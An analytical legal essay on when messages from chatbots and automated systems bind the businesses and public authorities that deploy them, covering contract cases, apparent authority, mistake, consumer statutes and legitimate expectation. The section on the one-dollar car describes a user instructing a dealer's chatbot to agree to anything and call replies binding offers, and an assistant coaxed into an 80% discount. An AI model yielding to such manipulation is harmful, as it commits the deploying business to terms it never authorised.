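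Germany's Federal Court of Justice interpreted an automated message in *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (2012), case X ZR 37/12. In September 2009 a man booked flights from Dresden to Larnaca for himself and a second person. He typed *noch unbekannt* ("not yet known") into both name fields for the second passenger, although the form warned that customers could not change a name after booking. The airline had no check on names because of the cost. Its system confirmed a booking for "Mr. Noch unbekannt" and debited €365.42 for the two travellers. When the man telephoned with a real name, the airline refused it, and he flew alone.

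The judges held that the person or company using a computer system makes and receives the declarations that pass through it. A declaration's meaning depends on how a human recipient could fairly understand it, not how the software is likely to process it. An automated confirmation can therefore accept an order if it states without reservation that the company will fulfil the order. But the form had ruled out naming a passenger later, so the man had no reason to read the confirmation as the airline's consent to a later naming, and no contract existed for the second seat. The airline had to refund €182.71 and pay €36.20 towards his lawyer's fees, but it owed no compensation for refusing to carry the passenger.

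Applied to chatbots, the ruling means that a deployer cannot disown a message just because its software wrote it. But if a customer types something the system was not built to handle, the system's failure to object does not count as agreement.

### Did the organisation make the bot look authorised?

When an employee promises too much, lawyers usually turn to the rules on authority. Actual authority is the power that the organisation gave the employee. Apparent authority arises when the organisation makes it look as if the employee has power to bind it. To establish apparent authority, the customer has to show that the organisation did something to suggest the employee had authority, that this led her to believe it, and that her belief was reasonable. English courts also expect her to have acted on that belief.

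The suggestion that someone has authority must come from the organisation, because otherwise any employee could gain any authority by claiming it. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), a manager at a shipping company falsely said that his superiors had approved a three-year charter. The other side knew that he could not ordinarily agree to such a deal on his own. The House of Lords held that the charter did not bind the company, which had done nothing to suggest that he had approval. An assistant therefore does not increase its authority by writing "I am authorised to offer you this discount".

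A later English case, *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993), makes this less strict. A customer knew that a bank's branch manager could not approve a loan himself, but the Court of Appeal held that his position gave him apparent authority to report that head office had approved it. The distinction between approving and reporting matters for assistants because few customers would think that a chatbot sets a shop's prices, but many would reasonably think that the shop had put it there to tell them the prices.

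Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that placing a bot in the official sales channel is generally enough to give it apparent authority. The business gives the bot its brand and an official role, and a customer cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one when she relies on it. Hinojosa adds that the business chooses to use the bot and can supervise it, so it should bear the cost of the bot's errors. This is a good reason to hold businesses to ordinary answers, but it does not entitle customers to rely on every answer, because apparent authority covers only what someone in that position would normally be able to do. A returns clerk, for example, can commit a shop to a refund but not to the sale of its building.

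The channel's purpose therefore matters as much as the company logo. *被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？* (People's Daily, 2026) describes a Chinese delivery rider who appealed a 50-yuan fine through his platform's customer service. The AI service agreed to refund it, but a human employee later told him that the AI's replies were only for reference. The platform had directed riders' appeals to that service and the sum was small, so the rider had good reason to think the decision was final. A deployer suggests that its assistant has even more authority if it connects the assistant to its systems, so that a discount code the assistant issues works at the checkout.

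Strictly speaking, a program cannot be an agent, because an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, owes that person duties and can be sued for breaking them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, a court does not need to rely on apparent authority, because the chatbot's message is the deployer's own.

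Comparing a chatbot to a human agent is still useful because it limits which promises bind the deployer. Attribution alone treats every message as the deployer's, even an absurd one. Under apparent authority, a court asks whether a customer could reasonably believe that this organisation would make this promise through this channel. A court that treats the program as a mere tool asks much the same question under the objective test, so the two approaches should usually lead to the same result. However, a customer whose claim against the deployer fails cannot sue the chatbot, whereas a human agent who exceeds his authority can be personally liable to the person he misled.

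### Mistakes that the customer can see

Digilandmall, a Singapore retailer, sold a Hewlett Packard laser printer online for S$3,854. On 8 January 2003 an employee of a related company, who was working on a training template, accidentally changed the price to S$66. Nobody at the retailer noticed for five days. By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers, and the retailer's system had automatically recorded the orders as successful and sent confirmations. Six buyers, who had together ordered 1,606 printers worth about S$6.2 million for S$106,000, sued when the retailer refused to deliver.

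Both sides accepted that the automated confirmations would ordinarily have created contracts. The buyers lost because they knew the price was wrong. A friend had told one of them online that he thought someone had posted the wrong price, and the buyer replied that he hoped the company had not already realised. Others had looked up what the printer normally cost. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that a party cannot hold the other side to the words of an offer if they know the other side does not mean them. The contracts were therefore void, meaning they had never legally existed.

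The court required the buyer to have actual knowledge of the mistake, which it could infer from the circumstances and which includes deliberately ignoring the obvious. If a buyer merely ought to have known, the contract stands unless the buyer also behaved unconscionably, in which case a Singapore court may set it aside. English courts probably do not recognise this exception. A buyer who honestly believed S$66 was a clearance price might therefore have kept a printer. If an assistant gave the same false price to thousands of people, the outcome for each would likewise depend on what that person knew.

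Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law offers deployers a somewhat different defence. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output. But the other party cannot rely on output that the business could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the business did not expect it. A careless customer can therefore lose even if she did not know that the business did not expect the output. States may leave Article 8 out when they adopt the rest of the model law.

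The first condition is difficult to apply to language models. Every deployer now knows that assistants sometimes invent rules, but none expects a particular refund rule to be invented on a particular day. The official guide refers to the circumstances of the particular action, which favours the deployer. By contrast, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that, for liability for harm, it is enough to foresee the kind of harm, so an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. If courts read Article 8 that way, it would rarely protect a company from its chatbot's inventions. Even customers who had spotted the error could rely on the invented rules unless another law prevented it. The guide's narrower reading therefore seems better.

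Businesses contracting with each other can avoid the problem by agreeing their own terms, which override Article 8. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. A consumer chatting with a shop's assistant will not have negotiated such terms.

### Whose knowledge counts when both sides use machines?

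*Quoine* concerned trades that no human saw until they were over, whereas the buyers in the printer case were people whose messages the judges could read. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also supplied most of the orders that kept trading going. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update its own trading program, so the program could no longer obtain outside prices and orders on the exchange dwindled. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, whose program had priced ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate.

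Quoine cancelled the thirteen trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won. The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the two customers had made no mistake about the terms, since both programs had worked as designed. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, but a false assumption about the background to a deal does not make the contract void at common law.

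The majority also considered what B2C2 had known. Because both programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the judges looked at the programmer's state of mind. They asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he had set out to exploit that. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trades would also have counted. The judges found no sinister motive on the part of Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote B2C2's software. He had included the price of 10 bitcoin mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened.

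Jonathan Mance dissented, because he thought it wrong to judge a trade by what a programmer had foreseen long before it, when any human trader who saw the price would have recognised a fundamental error. Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades because both sides recognised the mistake as soon as they saw them, nobody had suffered by relying on them and no third party had acquired rights. His approach is fairer in this case, but it leaves automated trades open to later challenge, which the majority wanted to avoid.

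Most chatbot disputes are simpler, because a human customer has read the answer and a court can ask what she knew. That will change as people send AI agents to shop for them. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose mental state matters when such an agent makes a contract without a human involved at the time. The majority's test still works in some cases. A user who tells an agent to hunt for pricing errors plainly means to exploit them, while one who asks for the cheapest printer does not. It is less clear what a court should do if the second user's agent records in its log that a price looks wrong and then buys anyway. Article 8 may work better here, since it is enough that a reasonable person in the user's situation would have known.

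*Quoine* also gives customers an argument. A deployer that lets a language model negotiate prices might have made the same kind of mistake as the two customers in that case, by assuming that its system would work properly. If so, it would have no defence of mistake at common law, even against a customer who knew of the mistake. Whether this argument succeeds probably depends on what the deployer delegated. A shop that sets its own prices and uses an assistant only to report them is like Digilandmall, because a misreported price is not the price it meant to charge. A shop that tells the assistant to bargain and sets no minimum is closer to the losing side in *Quoine*.

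### Statutes that turn statements into terms

A customer who bought something may not need to prove that the assistant made an offer or a promise, because some legislation automatically makes a trader's statements part of the contract.

| Provision | Statements covered | Main condition | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Consumer Rights Act 2015, section 50 | Anything said or written to the consumer, by or for the trader, about the trader or the service | The consumer took it into account in deciding to buy, or in a later decision about the service | Repeat performance or a lower price; sometimes damages |
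| EU Directive 2019/771, Article 7 | Public statements about goods by or for the seller, or by others earlier in the supply chain | It affects what the consumer can reasonably expect of the goods | Repair or replacement, then a lower price or an end to the contract |
| US Uniform Commercial Code, section 2-313 | The seller's factual claims, promises and descriptions about the goods | It is part of the "basis of the bargain" | The difference in value between the goods as promised and as delivered |

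Section 50 fits chatbots best because the consumer does not have to prove that the trader was careless or meant to promise anything. If a British airline's assistant gave a customer the answer that Moffatt received, and she bought a ticket partly because of it, the right to claim the discount after travelling could become a term of her contract. The airline's best reply would be that section 50 also takes account of anything the trader said or wrote on the same occasion to qualify the statement. Air Canada's chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. A court would have to decide whether a linked page with the opposite rule qualifies the chatbot's answer or merely contradicts it. It seems more natural to treat the page as a contradiction, since a customer who has received a clear answer has little reason to open the link.

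The section also covers decisions a consumer makes during the contract, so it could bind a gym whose assistant tells a member she can freeze her membership for free. But it applies only to services, so the shoe customer, who bought goods, would have to rely on another rule.

The European rule is harder to apply because it covers public statements, and a chat with one customer is not obviously public. An assistant that gives everyone the same answer comes closer to advertising. Even if the answer counts as public, the seller is not bound by it if it can show that it did not know of the statement and could not reasonably have known, that it had corrected the statement in a comparable way before the sale, or that the statement could not have influenced the purchase. A seller that logs its assistant's answers would struggle to show that it could not have known. A correction on a web page might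 not count as comparable if the customer had received the false answer in a chat. A customer may do better to argue that the answer formed part of the contract's description of the goods, which the directive protects separately.

Under the American provision, a seller can create an express warranty without using the word "warranty" or intending to give one. An assistant's statement that a jacket is waterproof would normally qualify, while praise such as "our best jacket" would not. The obstacle for the buyer is often a signed document. If the parties intend it as the complete and final statement of their deal, the buyer may be unable to rely on an earlier chat that contradicts or adds to it.

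Both the European and the American provisions concern the goods themselves, so they don't cover a false returns policy. None of the three helps a person who never made a contract, which is the main difficulty when an assistant agrees to an implausible price.

### The one-dollar car, the 80% discount and the sound card

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based assistant on its website. Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, instructed it to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then said he wanted a 2024 Tahoe, a large SUV that costs more than $50,000, and had a budget of one dollar. The assistant agreed and called the deal a legally binding offer, as instructed. Bakke posted the exchange online and the dealer took the assistant down, but nobody sued.

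The lack of human review would not have protected the dealer under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and one dollar can be valid consideration. But the claim would fail because Bakke could not reasonably have understood the reply as the dealer's offer. He had himself written the words that called it binding, and the dealer had done nothing to suggest that its website gave cars away. He also knew that the dealer did not mean to sell at that price. The case is too clear-cut to help decide when a less obvious chatbot promise would form a contract.

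The case of the 80% discount is only slightly harder. Hinojosa takes it from a February 2026 Reddit post about a small British business, so the facts are unconfirmed. A customer spent about an hour persuading the shop's AI assistant to create a discount and then keep raising it. At 80%, the assistant produced a coupon code, which the shop's ordering system rejected. The customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 anyway and typed the code into the comments box. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit.

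Shops do sometimes offer 80% off, so the figure alone does not prove that the customer knew of a mistake. The hour of persuasion and the rejected code are stronger evidence. Once the checkout had rejected the code, it was hard to keep believing that the assistant had authority to offer the discount, and she paid after that. Typing the code into the comments box also resembles typing "not yet known" into a name field. In both cases the system took the money without understanding the condition. The German judges did not treat that as consent and ordered a refund, which this customer received without going to court. She would have had a much better case if the assistant had offered 20% unprompted and the checkout had accepted the code.

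The sound card case is the most difficult of the three. According to People's Daily, a man surnamed Li was selling a used sound card for 1,000 yuan on a resale platform. He agreed to let the platform's AI handle the sale after the platform told him this would improve his chances. When a buyer haggled, the AI cut the price to 400 yuan. The buyer had already placed an order when Li noticed, and Li closed the order. He complained that the AI lowered the price as soon as anyone bargained.

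Here the buyer did nothing unusual, since people expect to haggle over second-hand goods and 400 yuan is a low but believable price for the card. Li had also chosen to let the AI deal with buyers, even if he had not realised that it could cut his price. The company in the Hangzhou case, by contrast, had not used its chatbot to convey any intention to pay. Under China's Civil Code, a contract for goods advertised online normally forms when the buyer successfully submits an order, if the listing is specific enough to be an offer and the parties have not agreed otherwise. The buyer therefore had a reasonable claim that Li could not simply close the order. Li could have asked a court to cancel the contract for a serious misunderstanding, but he would have had to show that this was more than a bad bargain made through the AI he had chosen to use.

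But Li did not control that negotiator. The platform built it, promoted it and decided how readily it made concessions. Unless the platform's rules provided otherwise, the UNCITRAL model law would probably attribute the sale to Li because he was using the system to sell his card. The model law does not affect any claim he might have against the platform for supplying a poor negotiator. If the buyer could enforce the sale, Li would lose up to 600 yuan, and his dispute would be with the platform.

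## When must a public authority keep to what it told someone?

Contract law rarely helps a person whom a public authority has misled. Someone who claims benefits, for example, is not buying them, and an official who explains the rules is not offering her a contract. Her usual route is judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the authority has used its powers lawfully. She argues that the authority's statement gave her a legitimate expectation, which the court should protect. English courts go further than most because they can make an authority keep its promise, not just hear her before breaking it.

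Under English law, a public authority must keep a promise only if the promise was clear and unqualified, came from someone entitled to speak for the authority, and was within the authority's powers. Even then, the authority may break it if it has a good enough reason.

### A clear answer to a full question

Courts in tax cases repeatedly start from *ex parte MFK Underwriting Agencies* (1990), according to Monckton Chambers (2011), a group of London barristers. Agents at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had asked tax officials whether the index-linked gain on certain bonds would count as capital rather than income, and believed the officials had agreed that it would. The judge, Thomas Bingham, held that taxpayers can rely only on a statement that is "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification".

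Bingham also required a taxpayer who wanted a ruling to describe the transaction in full, specify the ruling he wanted, make plain that he wanted a fully considered answer, and say what he would use it for. The agents lost their case. These requirements are demanding, but they have a purpose, because an official who knows that someone will invest millions on the strength of an answer is likely to check it or pass the question to a specialist. Few people who type a question into a chat window explain their request this fully.

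General guidance cannot depend on what each reader disclosed, so disputes about it depend on how readers would understand it. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Davies and another) v The Commissioners* (2011), better known as *Gaines-Cooper* after one of the taxpayers, concerned IR20, a booklet in which the tax authority, now HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), explained when someone who leaves Britain stops being resident there for tax. Under the ordinary law, that person must make a distinct break with their life in Britain, and whether they have done so depends on many facts about how they live. Robert Gaines-Cooper and two other men thought the booklet set an easier test. As they read it, someone who had lived abroad for long enough was non-resident if their visits to Britain totalled less than six months in any year and averaged less than 91 days a year.

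HMRC accepted that the booklet bound it, even where the booklet did not reflect the law. The taxpayers still lost, by four judges to one. The majority decided that an "ordinarily sophisticated taxpayer" who read the whole booklet would have realised that he had to give up his usual residence in Britain. They admitted that the booklet should have made this much clearer, and added that if it did not convey the requirement, it was too unclear to have any legal effect. Jonathan Mance, who later dissented in the Singapore case about trading programs, also dissented here. He thought it would be remarkable to require a distinct break when the booklet had not clearly said that one was needed.

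The majority's fallback argument is awkward because it means that an authority can avoid being bound by its own guidance if it wrote that guidance unclearly. AI assistants often give short, direct and specific answers, so a false one may well pass the test of clarity that HMRC's booklet failed.

Conduct can occasionally take the place of a clear statement. In *Regina v Commissioners of Inland Revenue, ex parte Unilever plc* (1996), the Revenue had accepted a company's late claims for over twenty years, then refused one without warning. The court called this an abuse of power, although nobody had promised that the practice would continue. The taxpayers in *Gaines-Cooper* argued similarly from past lenient treatment, but their evidence was too weak.

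### Who spoke, and could the authority do it?

*South Buckinghamshire District Council v Flanagan* (2002) settled that a public authority is bound by what someone says on its behalf only if the speaker had actual or apparent authority to say it. A lawyer prosecuting landowners for the council agreed that it would withdraw its planning enforcement notices. He had power to conduct the prosecution but not to give up the notices, and the council had done nothing to suggest otherwise. The Court of Appeal held that the landowners might well have expected the council to honour the deal, but that their expectation was not legitimate.

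An authority can also limit in advance who can speak for it. In *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners Ex p Matrix Securities Ltd* (1994), a local tax inspector had assured a promoter of property investments that investors would receive a tax allowance. The Inland Revenue's head office, which had earlier written that local assurances would not be binding, revoked this one. The House of Lords allowed it to do so, partly because of that letter and partly because the promoter had not described its scheme accurately enough.

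Neither case makes it easy for an authority to disown an assistant on its own website. The authority put the assistant there to explain the rules, so the public can fairly assume that it is entitled to do so. *Flanagan* matters more if the assistant purports to settle an individual's case, for example by cancelling a debt.

A promise can bind a public authority only if it is within the authority's powers, and most claims about misstated law fail on this condition. In *Rowland v Environment Agency* (2003), river authorities had for many decades treated a stretch of the Thames beside a private estate as closed to the public. The Environment Agency then concluded that the public had always had a right to sail there. The Court of Appeal accepted that the owner had a legitimate expectation of privacy, but the agency had no power to abolish a public right and so could not be held to a promise that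 would have done so. The owner was entitled only to have the agency consider her position when it used what discretion it had.

Human rights law softens this rule a little. In *Stretch v United Kingdom* (2003), a council gave a tenant an option to renew his lease, then later discovered that it had no power to do so. The European Court of Human Rights held that the tenant had a protected property interest in the option and that refusing to renew without compensating him was disproportionate. But he had paid for the lease and built on the land, and someone who merely received a wrong answer has a much weaker claim to any property interest.

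Estoppel faces the same obstacle. In *Maritime Electric v General Dairies* (1937), a Canadian electricity company mistakenly billed a dairy for a tenth of the power it used, and the dairy paid farmers more for their cream because its costs looked low. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, let the company collect the rest because a statute required it to charge the full rate. English judges have since largely stopped using estoppel against public authorities. According to an Estates Gazette case report, this is because legitimate expectation is better suited to public law, where other people's interests are also at stake.

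A booklet could bind HMRC to something more generous than the law because Parliament has given HMRC discretion over how it manages the tax system, which lets it make practical concessions within limits. A promise is therefore more likely to be enforceable if the statute leaves the authority some choice, which a fixed limit like the 30 days for the heating grant does not.

### Does the person have to have lost anything?

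English judges disagree about whether the person must have relied on the promise to their detriment. *Begbie* (2000) concerned assisted places, which were state-funded places at private schools. Before the 1997 election, Labour politicians promised that children who already had a place would keep it. Heather Begbie had one in the junior part of a Cambridge school and expected to keep it in the senior part. According to Tes' *Assisted places campaign over* (1999), the education secretary, David Blunkett, at first supported the promise and then corrected it. The Court of Appeal dismissed the family's claim because politicians in opposition do not speak for a public authority, and the later statements had not led the family to change its position enough to make the correction unfair. One judge, Peter Gibson, thought courts would find unfairness without detrimental reliance only in exceptional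 cases.

He also said that courts should be slow to hold an authority permanently to a statement a minister made by mistake. This is directly relevant to AI assistants, because their false answers are nearly always mistakes, not changes of policy. Much then depends on how quickly the authority corrects the error and what the person has done in the meantime.

The Privy Council rejected a claim by policyholders of a failed insurer in Trinidad and Tobago that was based on a previous government's assurances of support. Robert Carnwath, one of the judges, proposed a narrower doctrine that would protect promises to a defined person or group who had either given something in return or acted on the promise to their detriment. *The Narrow Approach to Substantive Legitimate Expectations* (Tomlinson, 2017) examines his proposal.

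Brian Kerr took the opposite view in the UK Supreme Court's leading judgment in *Finucane* (2019). He argued that the doctrine rests on good administration, and that letting authorities abandon undertakings at whim just because nobody can prove a tangible loss is bad administration. He did not have to decide the point, since the promise in that case concerned procedure. A claimant who has suffered no detriment can therefore still bring a claim, but she will find it harder to show that breaking the promise was unfair.

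### When may an authority break its word?

*Coughlan* (1999) is the leading case in which a court enforced a promise. A car accident in 1971 left Pamela Coughlan paralysed. According to Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*, she was living at Newcourt Hospital, which the local health authority wanted to close. In 1993 the authority moved her and seven other patients to Mardon House in Exeter and assured them it would be their "home for life". Five years later the authority decided to close Mardon House too, because it had become too expensive. The authority also believed that the law had passed responsibility for her nursing care to local councils.

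The Court of Appeal found that councils could not lawfully provide the kind of care she needed, and that moving her against her will was so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power. The judges were willing to accept the change of policy and to pay close attention to the authority's view of the public interest. But the authority had not weighed its promise properly, and nobody knew where she would go. It also mattered that the authority had made the promise to only a few people and that keeping it would cost only money.

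The judges left open whether the authority could have closed Mardon House despite its promise if it had first offered Coughlan a reasonably equivalent home. She also took a considerable financial risk by suing. The Independent's *Victim used life savings to fight case* reports that she spent her savings, mostly from £70,000 in accident damages, before she received legal aid, though she later recovered most of her costs.

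The judgment divided promises into three groups. In the first, which includes ordinary statements of policy, the authority only has to take its earlier statement into account, and a court will intervene only if the new decision is irrational. In the second, the authority has promised consultation, and a court will normally require it. In the third, the authority has promised a specific benefit, and the court itself weighs fairness to the person against the authority's reasons. John Laws, a judge in *Begbie*, pointed out that there is no sharp boundary between the first and third groups, and that courts intervene less in large questions of national policy. In a later case he suggested asking whether breaking the promise was a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate public aim.

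*Finucane* shows how much freedom this leaves a government. Loyalist gunmen murdered Patrick Finucane, a Belfast solicitor, in 1989, and a later official review found that agents of the state had furthered the killing. In 2004 the British government promised a public inquiry. In 2011 a new government chose a review of the documents instead, citing cost, delay and political developments in Northern Ireland. A senior civil servant wrote in an email that he could not "really think of any argument" against a proper inquiry. The Supreme Court agreed that the promise was unequivocal, but held that ministers could abandon it in good faith on genuine policy grounds. Finucane's widow succeeded on a separate human rights argument, and in 2024 the government announced an inquiry.

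The claimant has to prove that the authority made a clear promise. The authority then has to give its reasons for breaking it, as the Privy Council decided in *Paponette and Others v Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago* (2010). Taxi operators in Port of Spain had agreed to move to a new site after a minister reassured them that a competing bus operator would not control it. New regulations then gave the competitor that control. The government offered no evidence of why this was necessary, and the judges refused to assume that it had a good reason. An authority whose AI assistant gave a wrong answer would likewise have to explain what harm honouring the answer would do.

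A court may recognise a legitimate expectation without ordering the authority to fulfil it. In *Bibi v Newham* (2001), a London council had promised families permanent housing within 18 months because it wrongly believed they had a legal right to it (Oxford University Press, *Chapter 8 Notes on key cases*). The Court of Appeal found that the promise created a legitimate expectation despite this mistake of law, since the council had the power to house them. But other families were waiting for the same homes, so the court ordered the council only to reconsider and to give the promise proper weight.

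### How other legal systems differ

European Union courts protect a legitimate expectation only if it rests on precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from authorised and reliable sources. This resembles the English test, but EU law is explicit that an assurance cannot override a clear provision of EU legislation. A national official who misapplies such a provision does not create a legitimate expectation that the misapplication will continue.

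The highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, part of the Council of State, adopted a three-step test in May 2019 in a dispute about an Amsterdam roof terrace. The court first asks whether the authority said or did something from which a citizen could reasonably infer how it would use its power. It then asks whether she could reasonably think that the official was expressing the view of the body that held the power. The court judges both steps from the citizen's perspective, which makes it easier than before to rely on an official without formal authority. Third, the court weighs her expectation against other interests, including the law itself and the rights of neighbours. If those interests prevail, the authority may still have to compensate her for the loss she suffered by relying on that expectation.

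This last possibility is valuable because it lets the authority keep to the rule without leaving the person to bear the loss from the error. In English judicial review, the court must usually choose between enforcing the promise and giving the person at most a fresh decision.

In Canada, a public authority's promise may entitle someone to notice or a hearing, but not to the promised result. Courts can sometimes enforce the result on other grounds, however. In *Mount Sinai Hospital* (2001), Quebec's health minister had repeatedly promised a Montreal hospital a revised permit if it moved, then refused the permit after the move. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the minister had in effect already decided to grant the permit and could not reverse that decision.

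Australian courts restrict the doctrine even more. In *Attorney-General (NSW) v Quin* (1990), the High Court of Australia refused to hold a government to its former practice in appointing magistrates, and in 2003 it criticised *Coughlan*. Australian judges leave the merits of a decision to whoever has the power to make it, and more recently they have doubted whether the phrase "legitimate expectation" is useful.

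The United States offers the least protection when public money is at stake. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers told a local agent that they were reseeding 400 acres of winter wheat land with spring wheat, and he assured them that the government's crop insurance covered it. Regulations in the Federal Register, the official journal of government rules, excluded reseeded wheat. When drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government did not have to pay. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, arguing that it was unrealistic to expect farmers to read the Federal Register.

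Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The office gave him an out-of-date rule, orally and in writing. He took extra work, exceeded the current limit and lost six months of pension worth $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to restore it. The Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out money only as legislation provides, and the statute did not provide for a pension in his circumstances. The majority ruled out using estoppel to claim benefits that a statute forbids, but did not rule out every use of estoppel against the government.

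### Should a wrong answer ever override the rules?

The main argument for these refusals is legality. If an official's error could bind the state, any clerk could in effect amend a statute by misdescribing it, and a dishonest clerk could do so to help friends. This is a powerful reason not to enforce the promise, but a weaker reason to refuse compensation, because repaying what someone lost by following official advice leaves the statute unchanged for everyone else. A legislature can authorise such payments in advance, which also meets the constitutional objection in *Richmond*.

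Judges also worry about public money. The *Richmond* majority feared a flood of claims and expected agencies to respond by giving less advice, which would hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer. That prediction is worth taking seriously, but the court offered little evidence for it. John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, thought the constitutional clause had little to do with the case. He reasoned that Congress had already set aside money for pensions and the dispute was only about who qualified. It is hard to see why one retired welder should bear the whole cost of an official's mistake when the state could spread it across all taxpayers.

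Another objection is that people in the same position should be treated the same. Richmond would have kept a pension that the government denied to others with equal earnings. But the others had not followed false official advice, so their position was not quite the same. The objection has more force when a benefit is scarce, as in *Bibi*, where a home for one family meant a longer wait for another. In *Rowland*, enforcing the expectation would instead have taken away a public right. Paying someone a few hundred pounds from a national budget does no comparable harm to any particular person.

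Together, these arguments support treating the promised benefit differently from the loss a person suffers by believing the authority. Courts have good reasons not to order what a statute forbids, but much weaker reasons to leave the whole of that loss with someone who behaved sensibly.

### The letter nobody read

The cases so far concern statements that a person made or approved. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a computer's output is the authority's act. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest for paying late. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest, which it had discretion to do.

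Ian Celantano, the official who handled the request, discussed it with Pintarich by telephone. Celantano noted that he wanted the tax paid in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing to show his bank. On 8 December the office agreed by letter to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January, which it called a "payout figure" that included interest. The bank relied on the letter when it lent him money, and he paid on the due date. The office then pursued him for the remaining interest, which it put at A$344,604.90 in May 2015.

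Celantano had typed some details into a computer template and sent the letter without reading it. He could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. He also believed that he could waive no more than A$75,000, although he had authority to waive the whole amount.

Because Australian law would not protect an expectation alone, Pintarich argued that the letter was itself a decision to waive most of the interest, which the office could not later remake. All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant that the office accepted the lump sum as full payment of both tax and interest. Two of them still ruled against him. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so the letter was not a decision. The two judges accepted that this might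 seem unfair, but thought the situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

Duncan Kerr, the third judge, concluded that the office had made a decision, and he doubted that such cases would stay rare. He thought a court should ask whether the letter arose from the office's normal practices and whether outsiders would understand it as a decision. Celantano was doing his job and had the necessary authority. If he had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's error, nobody would doubt that the office had made a decision. Kerr pointed out that computers already make many official decisions without human thought, so the legal idea of a decision has to change. He was also concerned about the bank, which had relied on the letter when it lent money.

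Kerr's reasoning is more persuasive. Under the majority's rule, a letter binds the office if an official reads it carefully, but the office can go back on it if the official doesn't bother. The office also holds almost all the evidence of what happened, because a taxpayer cannot know what an official was thinking. A language model's answer would count as a decision under this test only if a person had reached the same conclusion first.

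Some facts favoured the office. Before he paid, Pintarich received three further statements of account showing that interest was still accruing. The majority also thought the letter could be read in more than one way. Late in the appeal, Pintarich tried to add claims in contract and estoppel, but the court refused because the office might have called different evidence if he had raised them at trial. The court therefore did not decide whether either claim could have succeeded.

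On 17 October 2018, the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). Lian describes how a senator then questioned the tax commissioners about the case in parliament. A later journal article, *‘It is a bad look’*, takes its title from a senior tax official's description of the refusal to waive the interest.

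Legislation can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's decision counts as the authority's. Kerr cited an Australian statute on business names that does this. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation, and the Finance Act 2020 confirmed that HMRC can use computers for certain tasks the law had given to its officers. After Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded repayments from Australian welfare recipients, a royal commission recommended reform in 2023, and the government began consulting on a general framework the following year.

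In English law, a legitimate expectation can arise from a representation as well as from a decision, so courts can largely avoid the question of mental process. They look at what the authority communicated and how the person could reasonably understand it. Pintarich would have had a strong case in England because the letter named an exact sum, the office had power to waive the interest, and he had borrowed heavily because of the letter. The same approach suits AI assistants, which usually give information about the rules without deciding anyone's claim.

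### Eight weeks abroad

In another invented example, a woman receives a benefit of £90 a week and wants to visit her mother abroad. She asks the benefits department's assistant how long she can be away, and it tells her her payments will continue for eight weeks. She books an eight-week trip. The statute allows only four weeks, so the department stops paying her after the fourth and she loses £360.

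An English court would probably find the answer clear, because it gave a number and attached no condition. The department might object that she had not disclosed everything relevant, and it would have a good point if the limit depended on the reason for her trip and she had not mentioned it. The objection would be weak if she had logged in and the department already held her details. It also seems wrong to expect a benefit claimant to ask for a "fully considered ruling", as Bingham expected investors at Lloyd's to do.

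She also has a good case on authority. The department had put the assistant on its website to explain benefits, and she had no reason to think it was not allowed to explain this one. She would not need to show that the assistant had made a decision about her claim.

The claim fails because the department cannot lawfully pay her for weeks five to eight, and a court will not order it to, however clear the answer was. Her reliance on the answer does not change this, although her case on reliance is strong because with the right answer she would have come home after four weeks and kept the £360. The department also doesn't need a policy reason for going back on what it told her, because its legal duty is a sufficient reason.

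The department could still make her a voluntary payment for its mistake, and an ombudsman could recommend one. She could also sue for negligence, though English courts are reluctant to impose a duty of care on authorities that administer benefits.

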